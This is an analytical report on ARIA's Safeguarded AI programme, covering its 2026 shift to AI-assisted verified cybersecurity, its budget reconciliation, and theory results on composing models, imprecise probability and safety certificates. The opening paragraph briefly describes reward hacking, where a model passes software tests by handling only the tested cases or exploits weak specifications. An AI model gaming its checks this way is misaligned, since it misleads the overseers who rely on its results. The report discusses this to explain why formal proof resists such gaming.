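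Dalrymple also expected progress in formal proof in particular, because AI companies want difficult new tasks on which to train their models, and a proof checker can mark answers automatically. A model trained to pass software tests may learn to "reward hack", or score well without doing the job properly, for instance by handling only the tested cases. That is much harder with a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple therefore expected companies to use ARIA's open tools to improve their models, which would in turn make the tools more useful. A model could still exploit a weak specification, as with the function that always returns 0.

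Dalrymple also wanted the programme to have an effect sooner. In August 2024 ARIA had described its work as fundamental research that might lead to new approaches to safety and governance in three to ten years. Fifteen months later he spoke of "shorter timelines to societal change from AI". A new organisation would have had to hire staff and build a secure facility before it could do much research, and its £18m and £3.6m had to last two years.

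### How the forecast has held up

METR's later results support the general part of the forecast. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times METR's January figure for GPT-5. In the January data, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

Neither number is very precise. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would still leave GPT-5 at nearly three hours, well above the old trend. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that long. The series therefore shows that models kept improving quickly after ARIA's decision, but not whether the pace has changed since spring 2026.

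A 50% success rate is often enough for finding proofs, because a checker can reject the invalid ones. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one valid proof more than 99.9% of the time. The real figure is lower because an AI model tends to repeat its mistakes. World modelling has no equivalent check. Ten attempts at a model of the grid might give ten different models, and a person would have to decide which, if any, was right.

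Results in mathematics are closer to what the strand was meant to develop. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language whose small kernel checks every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but anyone can run the checker on the Lean proofs.

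This is good evidence that companies would develop automated proof search without ARIA's £18m. It is weaker evidence about verified software, which needs separate benchmarks, and weaker still about physical systems. Mathematicians usually start from agreed definitions, whereas a team working on a grid has to decide what to include in the model, how likely each fault is and how much risk is acceptable before it can prove anything.

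The questions ARIA asked applicants would have been a more direct test. Scoring off-the-shelf models on each of the four objectives every few months would have shown which abilities were developing by default. Dalrymple gave no such scores in the interview, and for world modelling he was extrapolating from software tasks. In the revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA nevertheless planned its new applications around "current capability", which suggests it thought existing models were already good enough to begin the work.

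### What commercial models do not supply

Under the plan, a publicly funded non-profit would have controlled powerful AI, with a board that had no duty to make a profit. Better models can't replace that governance experiment. The sociotechnical strand was to look for weaknesses in how the organisation decided whether to release or deploy its technology. ARIA did fund a project in that strand on governance models for advanced AI research organisations, led by Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations. But a study can't show how a board behaves when a funder or commercial partner puts pressure on it.

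The experiment had also become less useful for preventing misuse. When ARIA dropped the second phase of the cyber-physical strand in early 2026, it explained that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If companies already sell models with dangerous abilities, keeping similar abilities inside one British non-profit protects people much less. This weakens the case for ARIA's secrecy rules, but not the case for testing whether such an organisation can keep to its mission.

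Independence from AI companies is harder to assess, because the original plan would have provided only some of it. The non-profit was going to build on a frontier model, and would have needed a company's permission to copy and retrain it unless the model's weights were openly available. An AI company could also have founded the non-profit as an affiliate. But the non-profit's own board would then have decided how to train the specialised versions and who could use them. A programme that relies on commercial models leaves those decisions to the companies that make them.

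An open proof checker lets users switch from one company's model to another's without trusting either, and all their existing certificates remain valid. They still need an affordable model that is good enough to find new proofs. They have no comparable protection when a model helps them write the specification or the world model.

The greatest technical gap is probably in modelling uncertainty. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events to which it gives a 10% chance actually happen. Strong results in proof and programming don't show that an AI model is well calibrated. The proof checker doesn't test this either, because the probabilities in a world model are assumptions of the proof. Suppose the chance of a blackout is proportional to the chance that a certain transformer fails. If the world model puts the chance of failure at one in 100,000 and the true chance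 is three in 100,000, the blackout risk is three times the figure in the certificate, even though every step of the proof is valid.

Companies also have less data to train models on here than in formal mathematics, where a checker can mark a million attempts in a day. A fault with a daily chance of one in 10,000 occurs on average once every 27 years. Engineers can combine records from many similar machines, but this assumes that the machines are alike and that future conditions will resemble past ones. When engineers can justify only a range of probabilities, a commercial model trained to produce one confident answer may not give a range unless asked. ARIA had included handling "various forms of uncertainty" in the first objective, and researchers in the theory strand are still working on the mathematics.

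## The revised plan, its budget and its measures of success

ARIA reviewed the rest of the programme after cancelling the machine-learning strand, and in early 2026 it dropped the second phase of the cyber-physical strand. That May it published a new thesis that made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also gave up on an international agreement and aimed instead to make society better able to withstand attacks and failures.

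### From power grids to cybersecurity

In its call of August 2024, ARIA planned the cyber-physical strand in two phases. In the first, about ten teams would spend 12 to 15 months finding out what customers needed, collecting data and writing models and specifications by hand. They would produce a "curriculum" of test problems, from simple to complex, to serve as benchmarks for the whole programme. In the second phase, full-time teams would use the programme's own tools to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using such a product by 2028.

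Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned to use their results to decide on the second phase in early 2026, but it cancelled that phase while the teams were still working. ARIA explained, without blaming the pilots, that the strand was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. In its view, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can serve attackers as well as ordinary users, might not become openly available.

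The reasoning seems to be that a good gatekeeper limits what anyone can do with a very capable AI if people can use the AI only through it, but does nothing to stop attackers who can buy the same AI through a chat service. In that case, the gatekeeper would still make a grid operator's own controller safer.

Events in 2026 support ARIA's claim only in part. In its cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model on general sale, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. So AI with worrying abilities was openly available. But Anthropic withheld its strongest cyber capabilities from general release that year, and OpenAI did the same in September. The public version of OpenAI's flagship model refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit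 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

"Falsifying" is therefore too strong a word for the most dangerous AI, which companies did hold back, at least for a time, but it is fair for AI that can find serious flaws in a major browser. The companies' restrictions are also quite different from the 2024 gatekeeper, since they depend on who the user is and what the model refuses to do, and don't require a proof certificate.

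The move to cybersecurity is easier to defend than the reason ARIA gave for it. Defenders need better software now if attackers already have dangerous AI, and if companies are withholding it, defenders have some time to prepare before a competitor releases something similar.

The move also reversed ARIA's 2024 decision to leave out verified software. ARIA had recognised that such software suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, because it needs no separate world model. But the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. By 2026 ARIA wanted to test whether AI could make verified software practical on a large scale. Ammann argues that it could in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters and written while the call was open. She concedes that formal methods are still a specialist's tool.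 Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

Another consideration was that feedback comes much faster in information technology, as Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025. His leading idea at the time was a verified firewall for connections that used to run over dedicated wires and now cross the internet, including those in power grids and air traffic control. So the programme might still help the grid, by protecting its communications instead of balancing its supply.

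ARIA also argues that software can favour the defender. An attack that consists only of sending data to a machine works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the code never departs from it, such attacks will fail. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (such as measuring a chip's power use) from this argument. It attributes 30–40% of a worldwide cost of several trillion pounds a year to the remaining attacks, and so values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. That estimate assumes a complete solution in use everywhere, so it can't be used to predict what a few projects might achieve.

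The hardest part of the 2024 plan was to write a world model of a physical system that is good enough to rely on. Even a successful cybersecurity project will leave this untested, because proofs about ordinary software don't usually depend on things like the chance of a storm or how many households have solar panels. Unless one of the first-phase teams gets that far with an extension, the programme will probably end without deploying a controller that has a proven limit on the physical harm it can cause.

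### The thesis of May 2026

ARIA bases the revised thesis on two changes since 2024: AI has progressed faster than it expected, and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. It cites METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as evidence of the first change, but gives no evidence of the second. It refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of both changes, but ARIA and Dalrymple discuss AI progress there without mentioning an international agreement.

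The 2024 plan depended on an agreement among the leading players in AI. ARIA now assumes that people will deploy powerful AI without one, so the programme's new purpose is to limit the damage. A hospital that installs verified software is harder to attack even if nobody else installs it. But the software doesn't stop a company from releasing an unsafe AI, so the new plan offers much less than the old one would have if it had worked.

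The thesis starts from the claim that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while verification has not kept pace. In ARIA's more modest example, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Even at that rate, careful human review can't keep up with many agents.

ARIA plans to have fleets of AI agents do the modelling and proving with its open-source toolkit. Dalrymple had designed the tools for controllers of physical systems, but in the November interview he widened their intended use to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. ARIA's most ambitious aim is for the toolkit to become a foundation for working with uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users. It compares the toolkit to the relational model, a mathematical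 way of organising data that Edgar Codd published in 1970 and that became the basis for the database language SQL and many products.

The thesis describes progress in terms of scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify, from a simple program to one whose behaviour depends on hardware, chance and neural networks. Scale is how close the result is to real use, from an isolated lemma to a maintained codebase that withstands changes and attacks. A cybersecurity project can make a lot of progress on scale and little on scope, whereas most of the theory strand's work is about scope.

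ARIA expects the programme to make a difference by three routes:

- Direct impact comes from the verified components that funded teams build, which real users can compare with what they have now.
- Ecosystem impact comes from researchers and companies that use the open toolkit for their own purposes. ARIA expects the most important applications to appear this way, after the programme ends.
- Discursive impact means changing what people in AI safety, engineering, governance and standards believe is achievable. It is what remains of the 2024 hope for a scientific consensus.

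The direct route may depend less on the toolkit than ARIA implies. ARIA defines success in the narrow sense as convincing demonstrations plus a toolkit that makes them possible. But the first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, and the finished tools are not due until August or September 2027, two or three months before the projects end. In her SoTA Letters piece, Ammann tells applicants to use whatever AI and tools they can get. A team could therefore succeed with commercial models and existing proof software. That would benefit cybersecurity, but it would not show that the programme's own tools were worth the money.

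ARIA does not know whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable" through 2030, and plans to keep monitoring how well alignment methods work as models improve. It is also unsure how quickly AI-assisted proof will spread beyond cybersecurity, and whether to open another applications call in 2027. A 2027 call would leave teams less than a year before the programme ends, but the cyber-physical pilots alone took 12 to 15 months.

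ARIA has not yet worked out who will maintain the open-source toolkit, write its documentation and decide who may change it after 2027. It also wants to know how verified products can then enter commercial use without losing the assurance that makes them valuable.

### Which criteria could fail

The table compares what ARIA hoped to achieve in 2024 with the thesis and cybersecurity call of May 2026.

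| Subject | 2024 | 2026 | Could the 2026 criterion visibly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI improves on existing operations in at least one narrow field | AI-assisted proofs about important systems, starting with cybersecurity | Yes, if ARIA keeps a record of the first targets |
| Guarantee | Proven limit on the probability of harm | Machine-checked proof of key security properties | Yes |
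| Resistance to attack | No separate test | Independent attackers test each system | Yes |
| Economic value | Billions of pounds at present value | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use | Not by 2027, because it is a forecast |
| Adoption | An organisation keeps a system in production | A credible path to adoption | Hardly, because a plan can satisfy it |
| Human control | Experts without mathematical training can use the tools | A small team can reliably steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents | Yes, but ARIA has not set a test |
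| Public consent | A workable process for deciding acceptable risk | Specifications close to what affected people would endorse on reflection | No |
| Wider use | Others repeat the results in more fields | Others build on the toolkit after the programme | Not by 2027 |
| Expert opinion | Consensus that guarantees would take under 15 years and keep over 5% of AI's value | People change their view of what is achievable | No, because ARIA sets no threshold |
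| International agreement | Leading players deploy powerful AI only with guarantees | None | Does not apply |

The technical criteria are the easiest to check, because ARIA requires the cybersecurity teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. Outsiders can then run the proof checker and look for omissions in the specifications. An attack that breaks a supposedly proven property would also be a visible failure.

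"Unprecedented speed and scale" is vaguer, but seL4 allows a rough comparison. ARIA expects a typical cybersecurity team to have two to four people working for up to 15 months. At the seL4 rate, four people working for 15 months (five person-years) could verify about 1,700 lines. A team that verified only 2,000 lines of similar difficulty would have gained little from AI, whereas 50,000 lines would be a great improvement. ARIA has not set a numerical target of this kind. A fair comparison would also need to include the cost of computing, for which ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 on average in each eight-week cycle.

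The method of choosing targets could hide failures. After each cycle, a team agrees a new target with ARIA, and ARIA intends to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious. This is sensible when AI is improving quickly, but a team that fails to verify a web browser's sandbox and moves on to a small parser may still finish with a successful proof. Outsiders will know that the team switched to an easier target only if ARIA publishes the targets that teams gave up.

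The adoption criterion is weaker than it was. In 2024 ARIA wanted an organisation to keep a system in production, which is a yes-or-no outcome. For the new projects, ARIA says it will assess whether a team has a realistic plan. The call sets one deadline, 12 months after a project finishes. If the team has taken no steps towards commercialising or deploying its system by then, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to open the system to others. For projects that end in November 2027, the deadline would be November 2028. But a few meetings with a possible customer could count as steps.

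Although the wording of the economic threshold has changed, "hundreds of millions a year" and "billions at present value" are roughly the same requirement. Savings of £200m a year for 20 years, discounted at 3.5%, are worth about £2.8bn today.

The measures of ecosystem and discursive impact are too loose for the programme to fail them within its lifetime. If no one outside the programme has used the toolkit by December 2027, ARIA can say that it expected the important uses to come later. It could make the ecosystem claim testable by setting a target in advance, such as the number of outside groups contributing code by the end of 2028. Changes in expert opinion would be harder to credit to ARIA, even if a survey found them, because AI companies' results in formal proof are changing opinions too.

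### The budget

ARIA has kept the programme's total at £59m since 2024, and its programme page still gave that figure in November 2026. The table includes each amount that ARIA has announced and not withdrawn. It counts the £18m only once, in the place ARIA moved it to.

| Strand | Announced | What happened later | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m | Call closed | £3.5m |
| Infrastructure and interface | £14.2m | Call closed | £14.2m |
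| Sociotechnical, first phase | £3.4m | Call closed | £3.4m |
| Machine-learning, first phase | £1m | Teams wrote proposals | £1.0m |
| Machine-learning, main grant | £18m | Cancelled and moved to tooling | £18.0m |
| Cyber-physical, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams; a few extensions possible | £5.4m |
| Cyber-physical, second phase | £8.4m | Cancelled; destination of the money not stated | £0 |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | £22m for eight projects; more awards possible | £22.0m |
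| Total | | | £67.5m |

The total is £8.5m too high. The £3.5m for theory is the least certain entry, but it is plausible because it comes to about £160,000 for each of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists. Without it, the total would be £64m, still £5m too high. The 2024 call also gives two figures for the second cyber-physical phase, £8.4m in the summary and £8.2m in the main text. A separate ARIA notice confirms the higher figure, but the difference does not affect the total because ARIA cancelled the phase.

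The original plan came to £53.9m, including the main machine-learning grant and the second cyber-physical phase. That left £5.1m of the £59m for anything ARIA had yet to announce. For example, ARIA had planned a second sociotechnical phase to study the effects of the programme's systems on society, but the revised thesis does not mention it. Dropping the second cyber-physical phase freed another £8.4m. Added to the £5.1m, this makes £13.5m, or about three-fifths of the £22m for cybersecurity.

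The other £8.5m could have come from several sources. Most of the figures are the sums ARIA offered in its calls, and it may have awarded less. It offered the £14.2m to between three and six teams, with no limit per project. But the five smaller entries in the table add up to only £27.5m, so to free £8.5m ARIA would have had to leave almost a third of that unspent. The sums may also not be directly comparable, because the £5.4m includes VAT where it applies and the others may not. ARIA may also have added new money, although it has not raised the £59m total.

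The most likely explanation is that the £18m and the £22m overlap. In the thesis, ARIA describes moving the £18m "towards" a larger commitment to tooling but gives no breakdown by strand or project. Some of the money may later have gone to cybersecurity. This explanation is a guess, because neither the thesis nor the programme page reconciles the figures.

The size of the overlap determines how much funding for the tools increased. ARIA originally announced £21.1m for the four tooling strands. If the strands received all of the £18m, their budget rose by 85% to £39.1m. If £59m is a firm limit and everything else cost what ARIA announced, they can receive at most £30.6m, an increase of 45%. ARIA also expects to fund a small number of additional cybersecurity teams at £2.5m to £3.5m each, and two more would reduce that maximum by £5m to £7m.

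## Mathematical results on modelling systems

Theory is a small item in the budget, but ARIA funded it first because most of the 2024 plan depended on it. The theory teams are looking for one mathematical language that can describe very different systems and the uncertainty about them. They have proved results about combining models and about reasoning with ranges of probability. The results so far are mostly proofs on paper, and it is unclear how much easier they will make verifying a real system.

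### The shared definition

Modelling a power grid takes several kinds of mathematics. Engineers describe the grid's frequency with a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at each moment. For equipment faults they might use a Markov process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, suits repairs. A repair uses up a token for a free crew and a token for a spare transformer, and produces a token for a working transformer. The controller may be a neural network. A late repair can cause a blackout, but a proof about the frequency can't easily use a result about repair crews, because the two models have different notations and proof methods.

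ARIA's call of April 2024 listed more than 20 kinds of model that the language should cover, and three ways to combine them. A model can switch between modes, as when a region loses its connection to the grid and has to run alone. Two systems can exist side by side and have to match at their boundary, as a national and a local network must have the same power flow through the substation between them. One system's output can also set another's input, as the weather does for a wind farm. The language also had to handle chance, choices whose probabilities are unknown, and processes that may produce no result. Changing one component should require changing only a small part of the proof.

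ARIA argues in the revised thesis that choosing one existing notation, though simpler, would limit from the start what people could model. It wants a common layer in which people can express each notation. In theory, neural networks fit into such a layer fairly easily, because a network is a continuous function. This is harder in practice, since ARIA wanted the language to handle a network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, so that proof methods could use its internal structure.

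No team had to solve all of this. Each proposed a problem that the final language might well depend on, with success criteria precise enough to write in a proof assistant such as Lean. Together, the teams were to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation, for the rest of the programme to use. One team leader would be its lead author. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but its project list has 22.

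The definition was due by September 2026, at the end of a second phase with an estimated budget of £1.9m. (This widens the gap between the sums ARIA has announced and the programme's budget to £10.4m.) In May 2026 ARIA still "aimed" to deliver the definition, along with a library of results about combining models. In its project list, which it has updated since the change of plan, ARIA calls the definition the "intended output" and names no lead author, so it is unclear whether anyone has finished it. The project that sounds closest is "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", led by Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh. Any delay would leave the infrastructure teams less time to turn the definition into software.

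### Boxes and wires

ARIA hopes that category theory can provide the common layer. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C, and a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. The theory deals only with how things connect, so the same theorem can apply to equations, programs and electrical circuits.

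In modelling, the arrows of a category can be drawn as boxes and its objects as types of wire. A wire that carries power in megawatts can't connect to an input for frequency in hertz. Boxes can be connected in sequence or placed side by side, which gives a string diagram. A string diagram has an exact meaning, unlike an ordinary engineering sketch, and people can prove results by redrawing it according to fixed rules.

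Suppose one box is a sensor that reports whether a power line is working and is wrong 2% of the time. The next box is a radio link that reverses the report 1% of the time. Each box stands for a table of probabilities, and joining the boxes means multiplying the tables. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the report that arrives is correct with probability

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 97.04%.

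The second term covers the cases where the two errors cancel out. An engineer who replaces the radio link needs only the new link's table and can ignore how the sensor works.

The rules for redrawing must suit the kind of system. In ordinary logic "x and x" means the same as x, but *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (2026) points out that this fails for random values. If each x is a separate toss of a fair coin, both come up heads a quarter of the time, while a single toss comes up heads half the time. A string diagram shows the difference by drawing two tosses as two coin boxes, and one toss used twice as one coin box with a wire that splits in two. The paper's main contribution is a complete set of rules for such circuits, meaning that the rules are enough to turn any circuit into any other that always behaves the same way.

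### A theory with two kinds of arrow

In the sensor example, every box turns an input into an output, but many systems have no clear division between inputs and outputs. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), developed with ARIA funding, offers a more general framework. David Jaz Myers leads the theory project on "double categorical systems theory" at Topos Research UK.

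Users of Libkind and Myers's framework must define what counts as a system, what its interface with the outside is, how interfaces connect, and how one system can simplify or simulate another. If these choices satisfy certain axioms, the general theorems apply. Libkind and Myers show how to make such choices for three ways of connecting systems. In the first, used for differential equations, simple state machines and Markov decision processes (Markov processes in which somebody chooses actions), systems feed their outputs into each other's inputs. In the second, used for Petri nets, systems merge some of their parts. In the third, used for some models from physics and control theory, systems share variables.

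The theory is "double" because it has two kinds of arrow, one for wiring systems together and one for comparing them. For example, a detailed model of a wind farm with 100 turbines, each either running or stopped, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, but a model that only counts the running turbines has 101. The simple model is an exact summary if the farm's outputs and its next count depend only on the current count and the inputs. Under the framework, the comparison then still holds when the farm is connected to a grid, so engineers can study the grid using the 101-state model.

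This is still some way from the language ARIA wanted. Libkind and Myers describe Petri nets and differential equations with the same kind of mathematical structure, but an engineer would still need a translation to connect a particular Petri net to a particular equation. Other researchers are extending the framework. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), which cites Dalrymple's thesis, deals with systems whose present state doesn't fully determine what they do next.

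Libkind and Myers also warn that one can't always work out how a whole system behaves from the behaviour of its parts. For example, let x and y be disturbances in two neighbouring regions of a grid. Left alone, each disturbance halves at every step. But suppose that each region also passes its disturbance on to the other:

next x = x/2 + y

next y = y/2 + x

If both disturbances start at 1, they grow by half at each step, to 1.5 and then 2.25. The pair is therefore unstable, even though each region is stable on its own. Some facts about the regions do carry over to the pair. For instance, if neither region has a disturbance, the pair stays at rest.

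### When safe parts make a safe whole

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove conditions under which safety does carry over. Matteo Capucci leads a separate theory project on specification languages, and both authors acknowledge ARIA grants. They build on assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985. Each component comes with a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Engineers must prove two things about it:

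- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

In the grid example, a region is safe if its disturbance lies between −10 and 10. After one step, at most 5 of the old disturbance remains, so the region stays safe on the assumption that no more than 5 arrives from its neighbour. But the neighbour guarantees only that its own disturbance is at most 10, which doesn't imply the assumption, so the proof correctly fails. If each region passes on only a quarter of its disturbance, at most 2.5 arrives, so both regions' assumptions hold and the pair stays safe forever.

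The reasoning is not circular, even though each region relies on the other, because a region's output depends only on its present state. If both regions are safe now, both outputs are acceptable now, so both regions will be safe at the next step. The proof can fail even when the system is safe, in which case the engineers may only need to choose different limits.

The theorem covers any number of components. Engineers have to show that the components' guarantees, together with an assumption about outside inputs, imply every component's assumption. Five components with 1,000 states each have a million billion combined states, but engineers can check the 5,000 individual states (with their permitted inputs) and then the wiring, instead of every combination. A second theorem lets them prove safety for a simplified model, such as one that tracks only how many turbines are running, and transfer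 the result to the detailed model.

Capucci and Myers also prove a version for differential equations, using Lyapunov functions instead of yes-or-no conditions. Connecting components can reduce the margin by which each is stable, and the result for the whole system is valid only if enough margin remains. Their general construction did not cover this case, so they had to build a separate one, which shows how hard it is to fit even closely related kinds of model into one framework.

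The results concern systems that must stay within a safe set or return to a stable state. They don't yet cover requirements such as "every alarm eventually gets a response", which Capucci and Myers hope to add. Capucci and Myers also leave practical implementation to future work.

### Ranges of probability

Imprecise probability is the mathematics of reasoning with ranges of probability instead of exact figures. For example, if two parts each have a 1% to 3% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of a failure depends on what one knows about how the parts are connected.

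| Event | The parts fail independently | Nothing known about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part fails | 1.99% to 5.91% | 1% to 6% |
| Both parts fail | 0.01% to 0.09% | 0% to 3% |

If two parts each have a 1% to 3% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is between 1.99% (1 − 0.99²) and 5.91% (1 − 0.97²). Without independence, it could be as low as 1%, if each part has a 1% chance of failing and they always fail together, or as high as 6%, if each has a 3% chance and they never fail together.

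Assuming that the failures are independent affects the first row little but the second row greatly. If one part is a backup for the other, the chance that both fail is what matters. A specification that limits this chance to 0.1% is satisfied if failures are independent. But if a heatwave might disable both parts at once, the chance could be 30 times the limit.

It also matters whether the two ranges describe the same unknown number. If both parts come from the same batch, they may have the same unknown chance of failing. If they come from different factories, one might be two percentage points more likely to fail than the other. Writing "1% to 3%" next to each part doesn't show which case applies.

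Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that such a loss causes problems when people combine models. The usual approach represents uncertainty as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. In April 2024, ARIA called convex sets an "elegant baseline" for combining chance with unknown odds. A month later, Liell-Cock and Staton argued that the leading version of this approach does not combine models properly.

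In their example, a program tosses a fair coin and draws a ball marked "true" or "false" from an urn whose contents nobody knows. It returns red for "true". For "false", it returns green after heads and blue after tails. If heads and tails share an urn, green and blue are always equally likely. If each has its own urn, the program might return red half the time, blue half the time and never green. A specification that allows blue to be at most ten percentage points more likely than green would hold with one urn but could fail with two. ARIA wanted certificates to cover such comparisons between probabilities.

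Programmers usually assume that they can swap two unrelated steps, delete a step whose result they never use, and move a step that begins both branches of an "if" statement to just before the statement. Liell-Cock and Staton use these rules to turn the one-urn program into the two-urn program. They move the draw to after the coin toss, then write it separately in each branch. Nothing in the resulting program shows whether the two draws come from the same urn. So any model that obeys all the rules must treat the two programs as equivalent, even though their risks differ.

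They solve this by naming every unknown choice, so that two draws with the same name come from the same urn. They prove that combining models this way never gives a wider range than the usual approach, and it can give a narrower one. They also prove that adding any further rules for treating programs as equivalent would confuse different ranges or stop programs from being combined freely.

The paper's proofs are for a very small programming language without recursion, so they don't directly cover a controller that runs indefinitely. Sam Staton now leads a theory project at the University of Oxford, but the paper appeared about two months before ARIA was due to notify successful applicants, so its central idea predates the programme's funding.

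The programme supported *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025), which turns this idea into string diagrams. Fabio Zanasi leads a theory project at University College London. Each box in the diagrams has ordinary wires for inputs and outputs, and an extra wire for every unknown choice. The paper gives a complete set of rules for the case in which each wire carries either "true" or "false".

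If a box has *a* unknown choices, it stands for 2ᵃ probability tables, one for each way the choices could turn out. With ten inputs, ten outputs and 20 unknown choices, the tables would contain about a trillion numbers. The diagram is much smaller, and the rules let people simplify it without writing out the tables. But Sarkis and Zanasi do not list software among their contributions, so it is not yet clear how much effort this saves in practice.

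The rules follow from a more general theorem. Under some technical conditions, the theorem takes one set of rules for chance and another for unknown choices, and provides rules for both together. It also applies to quantities with a bell-curve distribution. The work also includes diagrams that distinguish observing a value from setting it. For example, if a circuit breaker opens by itself, there is probably a fault on the line, but if a controller opens it, there may not be. Proofs about controllers need this distinction because a controller both observes the grid and acts on it.

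All these methods need somebody to supply the ranges they start from. Vanessa Kosoy's project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, may help with this. Learning theory studies what a system can reliably learn from limited data. Kosoy is known for infra-Bayesianism, which combines learning theory with imprecise probability. An ordinary Bayesian learner considers exact hypotheses and can go badly wrong if none of them is true. An infra-Bayesian learner can consider a hypothesis such as "the chance of failure stays between 1% and 3%, however it varies", and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. ARIA's list gives only the project's title, so it is unclear how much of this work the project covers.

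### The other sixteen projects

The table groups the remaining projects by subject, going by their titles.

| Subject | Project leads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in which many things happen at once | Nobuko Yoshida, Alexandra Silva, Amar Hadzihasanovic, Alex Kavvos | Protocols for autonomous processes; extended Petri nets |
| Probabilistic models and programs | Radu Calinescu, Pawel Sobocinski, Filippo Bonchi, Vineet Rajani with Dominic Orchard | A universal framework for random systems; ways to measure how far apart two models are |
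| Certificates and neural networks | Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe, Ekaterina Komendantskaya with Robert Atkey, Stefano Gogioso | Supermartingale certificates; faster calculations for verifying networks |
| General frameworks and abstraction | Nicola Gambino, David Corfield, Fernando Rosas, Jade Master with Zans Mihejevs | A unified semantics; world models at several levels of detail |

There is some evidence that the teams are working together, as ARIA wanted. Capucci and Myers hold separate grants and thank Giacobbe and Corfield, who lead two other projects. Sarkis and Zanasi build directly on Liell-Cock and Staton. But these researchers already share much of the same mathematics, and a single definition also has to suit the specialists in certificates and concurrent systems.

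### Is category theory worth the trouble?

ARIA argues for category theory on the grounds that Petri nets, circuits, programs and many other models are already diagrams made of parts and connections. If one theory covers them all, researchers can prove a theorem once instead of once for every notation. Capucci and Myers come close to this by using one general argument to derive assume-guarantee rules for state machines, including some that involve chance or unknown choices.

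Engineers arguably had much of this already. Pnueli's method is 40 years old and widely used without category theory. Capucci and Myers's example for differential equations recovers a known fact about connecting two stable systems in sequence, and Sarkis and Zanasi's rules for bell-curve quantities match an earlier set almost exactly. Reproducing known results is a sensible test of a new framework, but it doesn't show that the framework lets engineers do anything new. The work on imprecise probability is a better example, because requiring models to combine properly exposed a fault in the usual approach and led to narrower ranges.

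The mathematics is also hard to learn. In 2024 ARIA invited applications from makers of videos and interactive tutorials who could explain the "more arcane" concepts to engineers. The difficulty may matter less if AI agents do most of the modelling, as ARIA now intends. But people will still have to read the specifications and assumptions, and a diagram helps them only if they understand exactly what it means.

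A practical trial could settle much of the argument. Researchers could take a system that existing tools can verify as a whole, verify it in parts with the new methods, and compare the effort. Then they could replace one component and measure how much of each proof had to change. If the new methods work as ARIA hopes, their advantage should be greatest after the replacement.

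## Mathematical results on certificates of safety

A controller may have to keep a power grid safe for years, and no simulation can cover every path the grid might take in that time. A certificate avoids this problem by assigning a number, V, to each state of the system and limiting how V may change in one step. If the limit holds for steps from every state, it holds for every step the system takes, so engineers can check it once.

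Several of ARIA's theory teams work on such certificates, including teams led by Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. Their recent certificates cover a much wider range of requirements than older ones, but the published tests are on very small systems.

### Lyapunov functions, barriers and supermartingales

A Lyapunov function, such as x² for a disturbance x that halves at every step, shows that a system settles down.

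Engineers can use a barrier function, V, to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. For example, V might be below 1 in every state where the system can start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. Engineers then have to prove that no single step takes the system from a state where V is below 1 to one where V is at least 1.

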